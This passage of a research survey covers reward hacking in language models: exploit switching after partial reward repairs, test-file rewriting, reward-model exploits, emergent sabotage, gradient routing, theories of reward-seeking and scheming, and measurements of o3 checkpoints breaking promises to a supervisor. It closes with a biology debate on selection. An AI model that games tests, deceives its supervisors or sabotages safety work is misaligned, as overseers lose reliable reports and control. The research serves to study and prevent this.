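For three further copies, Beigi and colleagues repaired two of the three flaws and left the third. After 60 steps, these copies were exploiting the remaining flaw in 49% to 61% of their programs, depending on which flaw remained. Their explanations of that flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before their use of it rose. A reward-seeking model might behave this way, but so would any model that already tried all three exploits occasionally and was reinforced for only one.

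In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed models switching from one exploit to another in a similar way, although nobody had changed the reward. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models were also allowed to rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested this.

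In the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their programs still failed some of the new checks. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems legitimately and seldom succeeded. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. By the end of training, on held-out problems where they could still edit the tests, Phi hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%.

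Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest work earned so little reward, and they tested this in two ways. On easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama solved fewer and did go back. They then limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

They also suggest that the honest phase improved the models' understanding of what passes, which made the second exploit better than the first. Their own results count somewhat against this. If honest practice had taught the models to hack, cutting it short should have delayed the hacking, but the hacking came sooner.

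The retreat in this study is poor evidence about correction, since the first exploit stopped working without any correction, the second remained available throughout, and the retreat lasted only fifteen steps. The study does show that a correction has to provide an honest way to earn reward. Beigi and colleagues' corrected model had one, because about half of its programs passed the complete tests, and it stopped hacking for as long as the reward stayed correct. It resumed hacking when the flaws came back, so an honest way to earn reward doesn't make a model safe from a flawed reward later.

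Wu and Tang's measurements also bear on where the knowledge of exploits comes from. They built a direction for taking shortcuts from pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, and scored the model's activations along it. Hacking attempts scored much higher than other attempts. When they recomputed the direction after training, it was almost identical to the one in the original model, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (where 1 means the same direction). Reinforcement learning had changed how strongly the model engaged the concept while coding, but had barely changed the concept itself. Correcting the reward later should not be expected to delete the concept, since the model had it before training on the flawed reward.

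### Repairing the grader

Many tasks have no tests that engineers could repair, so the grader is often a reward model, whose flaws are harder to list. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies or short stories. When the reward model was the only grader, the scores it gave kept rising, while quality on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

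Their remedy corrects the reward during the run. Every five steps, a separate language model checks a sample of answers for habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a penalty for at most one new habit. A judge then subtracts half a point for each penalised habit in an answer. The "Okay" openings spread just as they had before until they were penalised, then became less common.

Under these penalties, the most common habits persisted at low rates to the end of training, while rarer ones vanished within a few steps. On held-out conversations, replies contained fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. The reward model itself never changed and continued to reward the habits, so in some replies a habit may still have raised the total reward despite the penalty. The remaining habits therefore may not be proxies that outlived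 their reward.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs of answers to the same prompts, in which the preferred answer had none of the listed habits and the rejected one had at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original examples. Optimizing against it went wrong in the same way as before. Its score rose while the benchmark score rose and then fell, although the exploits were mostly different.

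The policy apparently began its training afresh with the new grader, so it had never been rewarded for the old habits. The experiment therefore shows that a repaired grader can have other flaws that a new model will find, but not that a model carries its search for flaws over from one grader to the next. Testing whether the old habits persist would require a model already trained on the old grader.

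*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct reward functions in simulated control tasks, then trained new policies on them from scratch. The new policies performed almost optimally in traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic simulation. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A reward function that looks sound over one length of training may have flaws that appear only in a longer run.

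### What later safety training leaves behind

In an earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to abuse, starting with one where they could flatter the user. In a small share of trials, models that had completed the series rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. Retraining the models to behave well in the early environments made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

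MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through additional training documents, and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat on the tests, and it also began to misbehave in ways that no test had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

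The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, in which human preferences guide the model's answers to chat prompts. The model stopped misbehaving in evaluations that resembled chats but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, where it works through a longer job with tools. Tests limited to conversation would have missed this remaining misbehaviour.

This split has the same explanation as the case of the robot that trained only in bright kitchens. The safety training used chats, and nothing in it penalised sabotage during a coding job. Consistent with this, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a more diverse set of safety-training prompts prevented the problem. The behaviour therefore survived because the narrower training missed it, and we don't need to suppose that it resists correction in general.

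Another of their remedies, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in its training prompts that cheating on the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated but didn't become misaligned elsewhere, so the wider misbehaviour depended on the context in which the model learned to hack as well as on the hacking itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced both the spread of misbehaviour and the effect of inoculation prompting in an open-source environment, with four or five training runs for each setting. It also tried to control the spread by first training models on documents that describe desirable beliefs. Such a model could appear to hold the beliefs and still generalize badly from later training, so good behaviour before a run with a flawed reward is weak evidence of good behaviour after it.

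The content of corrective examples also matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model learned to hack from 605 demonstrations mixed with harmless examples. It scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking on new tasks, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Leaving out 151 of the demonstrations made no difference, but replacing the same 151 with good-faith answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points. Both changes were made before training began, so the experiment tested prevention rather than correction partway through training. The results agree with those of the two-weight model for misleading and absent proxies.

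### Confining hacks to weights that can be removed

If a corrected model keeps what it learned from the faulty reward, engineers might prefer to remove it, which requires knowing where in the model it is. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose that location before training. They freeze a pretrained model and add two sets of new neurons to each of its layers. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack during training, only one set of neurons (the "forget" set) receives the update. Other attempts update both sets. After training, they delete the forget set.

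The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its hacks. This matters because monitors miss some hacks. Ward and colleagues tested the method on an arithmetic game in which an 8-billion-parameter model could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor recognised. When they used the monitor to penalise the model instead, it gave up the recognised hack completely but used another on about 26% of attempts, so anyone relying on the same monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating. Like Beigi and colleagues' partial repairs, the incomplete correction moved the hacking elsewhere.

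With gradient routing, the model used the recognised hack on up to 38% of attempts during training. Deleting the forget set cut hacking of every kind to 1.6%, below the model's 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its success rate at the game, measured where cheating was impossible, was 79%, up from 60%. The same architecture without the routing still hacked on roughly 22% of attempts after the researchers deleted one of its sets. Engineers therefore have to direct hacking into a removable set while the model is learning it, so the method can't be used on models already trained in the usual way.

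The deleted neurons also affected cheating outside the arithmetic game. In a different programming environment, the model with both sets of neurons cheated on 40% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the original model and 10% for the model without the forget set. The model with both sets mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its programs, which it had no chance to practise in the arithmetic game. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, it cheated about as often as the original.

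The method also worked for hacks that the monitor missed, for reasons that are less clear. In the arithmetic game, there was little to remove. These hacks never became common during training, probably because the model was already earning full reward from the hack that the monitor caught. In some smaller environments, a tiny model used undetected hacks throughout training, and deleting the forget set still suppressed them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set absorbs updates that resemble what it already does, but they say their evidence for this is weak.

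They also tried to bring the hacking back. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions, in many of which the agent had cheated. They then gave it 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The routed model never cheated, while the model without this training cheated on about 30% of the tasks and a version trained without routing cheated on about 80%. By this measure, little latent hacking remained in the routed model. However, each method had only one training run, and models trained with most methods rarely hacked without the prompt.

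Gradient routing also has drawbacks. Some useful skills may end up in the forget set and be removed with it, and the routed models often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty. A model that hacks on every attempt has the same problem as the robot that always went to the window.

Deleting the neurons also doesn't protect a model against the next flawed reward. The original model had no forget set either, and it still learned to hack. At best, removal prevents the model from relearning the hack faster than it learned it the first time.

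## The grader as a proxy: predictions and a measurement on a frontier model

The corrections in the earlier experiments gave a model cases where its proxy earned no reward, such as a level with the coin in the middle or a hack that failed the repaired tests. No such cases exist when the proxy is the grader's verdict, because a model that works out what the grader checks and does it earns reward in every training episode, whichever grader the engineers use. Researchers have mostly made predictions about this proxy, but one group has measured how strongly it influences a frontier model's behavior.

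### Why varied training does not break this correlation

In the two-weight model, training on examples where the proxy and the reward disagreed removed the proxy. The grader's verdict has no such exceptions, however much the engineers vary the training. While the grader is accurate, the intended task has no exceptions either, so a model can rely on the task, the verdict or any mixture of the two and earn the same reward. Once the grader makes mistakes, honest work on those examples earns less than whatever the grader accepts. The intended task then has exceptions, and continued training pushes the model towards the verdict and away from the task.

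*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree and applies the term only to models that represent their grader. The definition excludes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, because it did not represent a grader. It includes a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, along with stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

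When a reward-seeker is wrong about what its grader checks, it loses reward, and further training usually makes its beliefs about the grader more accurate. The same kind of training that removes a window habit therefore makes a reward-seeker better at getting high scores from graders.

The definition doesn't specify what such a model will do when there is no grader. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, distinguishes a system that tries to get reinforced from one that does whatever would have been reinforced if training were still running. The two behave alike during training, but they can behave differently after it ends, or if they get a chance to edit the code that scores them.

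### Does reward become a goal?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model's habits and need not become something the model pursues. A policy-gradient update strengthens the computation that led to a rewarded action. If an agent in a maze earns reward for turning right when the exit is on the right, that computation had to distinguish exits from walls, so training builds up features for both. The computation didn't have to represent the memory location that stores the reward, so this argument gives no reason to expect a feature for it. A model could even memorise a good action for every training situation and have no concept of reward.

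Turner also points out that an agent influences its own training data. In his example, past rewards have taught an agent to look for raspberries, which are worth 1 point, and it now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it never enters the maze, no update pushes it towards blueberries, just as no update corrects the robot that never drops a plate in the sink. Turner thinks an agent that foresaw how the blueberry would change it might even avoid it on purpose. Critics doubt this, because an agent that can predict the effect of an update can also predict the 100 points, and would normally go for them.

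The main reply to Turner is that lower loss is a reason to expect reward-tracking. If gradient descent could arrive at either of two models, a lower loss for one is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient descent will arrive at that model. A model that understands its situation well should score at least as well by doing what it expects to earn reward as by trying to complete the task, and better wherever the grader is wrong.

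Kokotajlo makes the same case and then lists reasons to doubt it. The grader may be so accurate during training that doing the task and satisfying the grader never conflict, or the two may conflict too rarely to matter in a finite training run. Some other feature may also track reward perfectly and be easier to learn.

The one-logit model of a habit gives a rough scale for that last possibility. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 0.1% of its attempts, and that this adds 0.1 to the reward. With a step size of 1, the reasoning takes about 10,000 average updates to spread to half of all attempts. If the reasoning adds 0.1 in only 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest, it takes about a million.

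Turner and his critics therefore disagree mostly about the training data: how often honest work and the grader's verdict come apart, and how often a model happens to reason about the grader in the first place. Forecasts differ accordingly. Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated the chance that reward would feature prominently among the goals of a hypothetical AI system that can do the work of a research engineer. He said 50%, and they said 5% and 20%. For other proxies, including generally useful aims such as acquiring resources, the three estimates were 50%, 80% and 50%. (A system can have several prominent goals, so the figures need not add up to 100%.)

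### Motivations that behave alike in training

A model that reliably does what the grader rewards may have any of several motives. Alex Mallen, who developed the behavioral selection model with Buck Shlegeris, describes three kinds of such models. Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers, want reward, or influence over the model's later behaviour, for its own sake. Schemers want the same influence as a means to power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. Kludges are collections of proxies that happen to fit the training tasks, such as hard-coding answers to tests and flattering the user. In training, all three would exploit a flawed grader whenever they could.

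A schemer, a reward-seeker and a kludge would behave differently in deployment. A capable schemer might disable oversight or influence how engineers train the next model, and a capable reward-seeker might find new ways to obtain high scores. Mallen thinks a kludge is unlikely to pursue new strategies competently, because its parts are tuned to the training tasks. The earlier experiments apply most directly to a kludge, since engineers can give it examples in which flattery or hard-coding fails.

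Mallen says his account leaves out how reflection and deliberation change a model's motivations, and that these processes could turn out to be the main cause of those motivations. It also leaves out many of the concrete ways a motivation can arise. By analogy with human culture, he expects motivations to keep changing in deployment as models gain memory and exchange information with each other.

If several motivations earn the same reward, how common each one is at the start can determine which one training reinforces most. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* shows this with a softmax policy that chooses between ineffective, aligned and misaligned thinking patterns. The aligned and misaligned patterns succeed equally often in training and differ only in new situations. Since their advantages are equal, the policy-gradient update strengthens the more common one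 more, and its lead keeps widening.

Suppose that ineffective attempts always fail, aligned and misaligned attempts always succeed, and a model starts at 90% ineffective, 6% aligned and 4% misaligned. When training has cut failures to 10%, 73% of attempts are aligned and 17% are misaligned. At 1% failures, the shares are 91% and 8%. If the model instead starts at 4% aligned and 6% misaligned, the misaligned pattern becomes the most common, but the scores are the same at every point in training.

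The outcome is different when the rewards are unequal. Geodesic also considers a model that can earn 1 by hacking but only 0.8 on average by doing its tasks faithfully, because some are too hard for it. If the starting mix favours faithful work, the model learns that first, but with enough training hacking always takes over. In this setup, the argument from lower loss therefore holds in the long run whenever the grader's flaws give hacking a higher score, and the starting mix matters most when they don't. Geodesic says these results don't prove that language models behave the same way.

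### A toy model with many environments

Neither argument explains why a model would learn to reason about graders in general instead of learning a separate trick for each task. *Physics of RL* (2026) offers an explanation based on the number of different training environments. It divides a model's attempts in each environment into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward is then

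R = p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, s is the average reward of those attempts (the reward-seeking skill) and l is the average reward of the others (the local skill). All three lie between 0 and 1, and training can change each of them. Gradient ascent on R moves their log-odds at these rates, apart from constants that set how easy each one is to learn:

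- reward-seeking share: p(1 − p)(s − l)
- reward-seeking skill: p · s(1 − s)
- local skill: (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, which makes it hard for rare reasoning to spread in a single environment. Suppose the model reasons about reward 1% of the time (p = 0.01), and its skill is 0.6 when it does (s) and 0.4 when it relies on the local skill (l). The local skill initially grows at a rate of 0.238, and the reward-seeking share at 0.002. By the time the local skill reaches 0.6, the reward-seeking share has risen from 1% to only 1.003%. Reasoning about reward then has no advantage, so its share stops growing.

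Now suppose there are 120 such environments. Learning to debug a program may not help with a geometry problem, but asking what the grader checks could help with both. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and local skills don't transfer at all, the first two rates become 120 times as large and the third stays the same. Reward-seeking then takes over in all the environments before the local skill reaches 0.7.

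Real transfer would lie somewhere between these extremes. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and in similarity to each other, more variety still favoured reward-seeking. This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. When reward-seeking started with a smaller share, it took more environments for it to win. The relationship was roughly linear on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplied the required number of environments by about the same factor.

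If this is right, training on more varied environments, which helps against ordinary proxies, could encourage reward-seeking. Varied levels prevented the coin agent from learning to run to the right because the coin was at the end of only some levels. But the grader is present in every environment, so greater variety gives a model more chances to learn about it and leaves fewer other shortcuts that work everywhere.

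*Physics of RL* presents the model as a source of hypotheses and lists its unrealistic assumptions. The model assumes that every attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't, that a single number describes the tendency to seek reward in each environment, and that the effects of transfer add up. It also assumes that an AI that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at it when it does think about reward. This is hard to believe, since knowing what the tests check is of little use to an AI that can't write the program. If anything, correcting this assumption would favour reward-seeking, because skill at reward-seeking attempts would then rise along with the local skill.

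A reader of the post objected that the theory should include a penalty for learning skills. If reward-seeking saves a model from learning thousands of separate skills, the penalty would help it spread. If reward-seeking depends on having those skills anyway, the added penalty for reasoning about reward might prevent it from spreading. The reader also noted that broad usefulness can't define reward-seeking, because arithmetic is useful in many environments too. The post proposes testing the theory on language models in which researchers can set and measure the skill gap and the amount of transfer, but reports no such test.

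### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend can behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed. They avoided putting the new belief in the prompt because the models often recognised such prompts as tests. One model said it should side with the user because graders would reward that, which makes its choice impossible to interpret.

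They instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated articles, memos and textbooks that present a false claim as true. The claims were about coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a list comprehension, a compact one-line notation. One document claims that solutions with comprehensions pass the grader's quality checks 96% of the time. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

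An early version of the method failed because the model extended beliefs about one party to others. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt the grader's preference only because it assumes users share it.

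The final method therefore sets the grader against another party in every comparison. The researchers train two copies of the same model. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers a feature f and the opposing party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of answers that show the feature, the grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

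Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, split equally between the two parties. A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, one that always followed the other party would score −100, and one that ignored both would score 0. For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting them, because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

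The opposing parties were users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. The law served as a control, since a model should have little reason to care about it. Comparing these parties shows whether a model has become more responsive to authorities of any kind.

### Checks on models with known dispositions

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points against users on comprehensions. But in three other kinds of coding test, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader.

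The researchers attribute this result to that particular model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role less well than the others. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader 99% of the time. Training did move its gaps in the right direction. Still, the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size, especially since a difference in how convincing the documents are could favour one party in every measurement.

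For a more independent check, Højmark and colleagues tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both models had learned to cheat on the tasks by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version on the choice between comprehensions and loops. The grader gap, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b started seeking reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and did so more openly.

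The documents never mentioned editing test files, and choosing comprehensions is unrelated to cheating. If the models had learned only to edit test files, there would be no obvious reason for their coding style to follow the grader's supposed preference. In gpt-oss-120b, at least, training on a flawed reward seems to have strengthened a general tendency to satisfy the grader. That would help explain why a model can switch to another exploit after one is corrected, as when Beigi and colleagues repaired two of three flaws and their model turned to the third.

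### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief, and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task. In ten, the code was part of a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the code's style.

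On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties rose from the early to the late checkpoint. Preferences between users, leadership and EU law stayed closer to zero and changed much less. The rise was clearer in some tests than in others. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's advantage grew between the two checkpoints.

| Test | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
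|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken promises | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gap between the grader and users probably shrank on the ethical dilemmas. The researchers don't know why the rise was weaker in some tests. Those tests may provoke less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often during them.

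A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. To finish its task, the model needed a restricted file-editing tool, and to get access it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

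| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

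The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it trained on any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Training on documents in which the grader values task completion left that rate almost unchanged. Training on documents in which the grader values honesty removed most of the dishonesty, even though the leadership in those documents preferred finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, promise-breaking fell well below its original rate with both sets of documents, probably because both contain long discussions of honesty.

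This differs from how a fixed habit persists. The agent that followed the anti-expert kept following it while collecting penalties, because nothing it observed changed its policy. But the late o3 checkpoint mostly stopped breaking promises after its beliefs changed, although no grader had rewarded it for honesty. A behaviour that depends on a belief in this way could also return as soon as the belief changes back. Beigi and colleagues' model needed 22 updates on the flawed tests to relapse, but a strongly reward-seeking model might need none if it could tell that the flawed tests had returned.

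A reward-seeker's dependence on the grader can persist, while its honesty or cheating doesn't have to persist by itself. In the o3 run, this dependence grew as training continued. The run doesn't show whether the dependence would survive an attempt to remove it, because satisfying the grader earned reward throughout.

### Other explanations for the growing gap

Later checkpoints might simply use the documents more. Højmark and colleagues found that these checkpoints mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. On the ten dilemma tasks, among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning, the share mentioning the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to about 11% at the late one. If a model always sided with the grader when it recalled the documents and ignored them otherwise, this rise alone would increase its gap elevenfold without any change in its disposition.

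The comparisons between other parties don't rule out better recall as an explanation for the rise. A model with no preference between users and EU law would show a gap near zero however often it recalled the documents, so those comparisons would stay flat while the grader gap grew. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled the preferences in its reasoning. The average grader gap still rose against all three parties, with a probability of at least 0.997. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each dilemma task, and none on several tasks. Better recall probably explains part of the rise, and the evidence that it doesn't explain all of it comes from a small and unusual set of answers.

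Højmark and colleagues answer some other objections more firmly. The gap also grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used raw rates instead of log-odds. When they asked the models directly about the documents, early and late checkpoints answered about equally well. They did not test whether coding tasks bring graders to mind more readily than users or executives. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code.

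The documents can also change the disposition the researchers are trying to measure. Before training on the documents, the three validation models served their assigned party about 70% of the time when the parties' wishes conflicted. Afterwards they did so 37% to 46% of the time, although they still clearly favoured that party. Some models also produced garbled answers, which the researchers discarded. The researchers did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after this training, so they may have missed other changes.

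Most results also come from a single training run per setting. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with largely overlapping sets of documents, and the rates varied by up to 6 points. That variation is small compared with a gap of 78 points, but not compared with a gap of 16. A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't influence it. The method may also stop working on models that can detect that their beliefs have been altered.

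### Grader awareness in other models

All the o3 checkpoints came from one run, and none had received safety training, so the measurements don't show how reward-seeking a finished product is. Evidence from other companies' models is less direct, and much of it comes from system cards, which are developers' documents that describe a model and its safety tests.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's activations. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of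 the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues summarize these findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model can think about its grader and then disregard what the grader rewards. The suppression experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward. But it doesn't show whether the model would do what the grader rewards or what the developers want if the two conflicted.

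Reading only a model's visible reasoning can also lead an engineer to underestimate how often it acts on beliefs about its grader, since the model may not mention them. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Safety training might reduce the grader gap, or it might leave the gap as wide as before and teach a reward-seeker that the graders of safety tests reward honesty. The evidence on this is only preliminary. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. A direct test would be to measure the grader gap in the late o3 checkpoint before and after safety training, but they report no such comparison.

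## Biology: selection for causes and the spread of correlated traits

Evolutionary biology has a version of the proxy problem. A trait can spread because it helps organisms survive and reproduce, or because they inherit it together with another trait that does. While the two traits always occur together, the population looks the same in either case. Philosophers have argued about whether the theory of natural selection can distinguish the two cases. Biologists have worked out how fast the useless trait spreads, what stops it and how long it lasts afterwards.

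### Sober's sorting toy

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished "selection for" a trait from "selection of" a trait in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, for whatever reason. Sober (2008) points out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that only the definition of "selection for" mentions causes.

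He illustrates the distinction with a toy that contains coloured balls and several discs with holes, which get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Every red ball is large, every yellow ball is medium-sized and every green ball is small. Shaking the toy upright leaves the red balls at the top, the yellow ones in the middle and the green ones at the bottom.

The toy selects small balls, which fall through its holes to the bottom. It also selects green balls, because they are the same balls. They get through because of their size, so there is selection for smallness but only selection of greenness. Adding a small red ball and a large green one would show the difference, because the red ball would fall to the bottom and the green one would stay at the top.

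Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Suppose that some organisms in a population have hearts, others don't, and those with hearts leave more offspring. Pumping and thumping then become more common at exactly the same rate, although only pumping helps. On Sober's account, there is selection for pumping, but selection of both pumping and thumping.

### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's objection

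In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that the theory of natural selection has no right to this distinction. They accepted that living things share common ancestors, and their objection was philosophical. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true. For example, pumping would have spread without thumping if the two had been separable.
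2. Such claims can be true only if a mind does the selecting or if there are laws about selection for particular traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

They concluded that there can't have been selection for pumping but not for thumping. A dog breeder has a purpose, and so can choose puppies for their coats without caring about their tails, even if the two traits always occur together. Natural selection has no purpose, so on this view something else has to determine which trait it favours.

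They justified the fourth step by arguing that a trait's value depends heavily on circumstances. Being large helps some animals and harms others, and both large and small animals are common. Fodor compared this to getting rich, which people do by inheriting money, working hard, robbing banks or being lucky. He thought a general theory of getting rich was therefore unlikely.

Sober accepts the first and third steps. He disputes the fourth, arguing that dependence on circumstances doesn't rule out laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else with mass, yet there is a law of gravity. He adds that evolutionary biology has many generalizations of the required kind, although biologists usually call them models.

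Sober's example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. If a population of 60 males and 40 females produces 120 offspring, the average male has two offspring and the average female has three, because every offspring has one father and one mother. A parent who produces daughters can therefore expect more grandchildren than one who produces sons. If mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, there is selection for producing daughters whenever males are in surplus. Sober regards this as a mathematical truth. Someone who insists that laws must be empirical could refuse to call it a law, but it would still support claims about what would have happened, and the second step would then fail instead.

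Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that we know the toy sorts by size only because we know how it works inside. They add that what a sieve selects depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober replies that the user's purpose decides whether large or small balls count as winners, but colour makes no difference to a ball's path in either case. In natural selection, nobody has to stipulate what counts as winning, because the outcome that matters is always survival and reproduction.

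The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that scientists can find out which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. In their example, one can test whether whisky or ice makes a drinker tipsy by serving each without the other. Biologists run the same kind of test when they disable one gene, then another, then both. When Fodor debated Sober in 2010, he denied that his book with Piattelli-Palmarini rejects all claims about selection for one of two inseparable traits. He said its main thesis is that there can't be a theory of selection for traits.

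Sober thinks that concession nearly settles the matter. In his view, selection for a trait is the trait's causing reproductive success, so anyone who accepts that there is a fact about the cause has accepted that there is a fact about selection for it. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had asked for a mechanism that connects the two, and Sober answers that there can't be one because they are the same thing. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected to this kind of definition because it seems to reduce the theory to the claim that a trait causes reproductive success because it causes reproductive success. That explanation would be empty if biologists were trying to explain the trait's effect on reproduction, but they want to explain why hearts are common now, and the benefits of pumping blood in earlier generations explain that.

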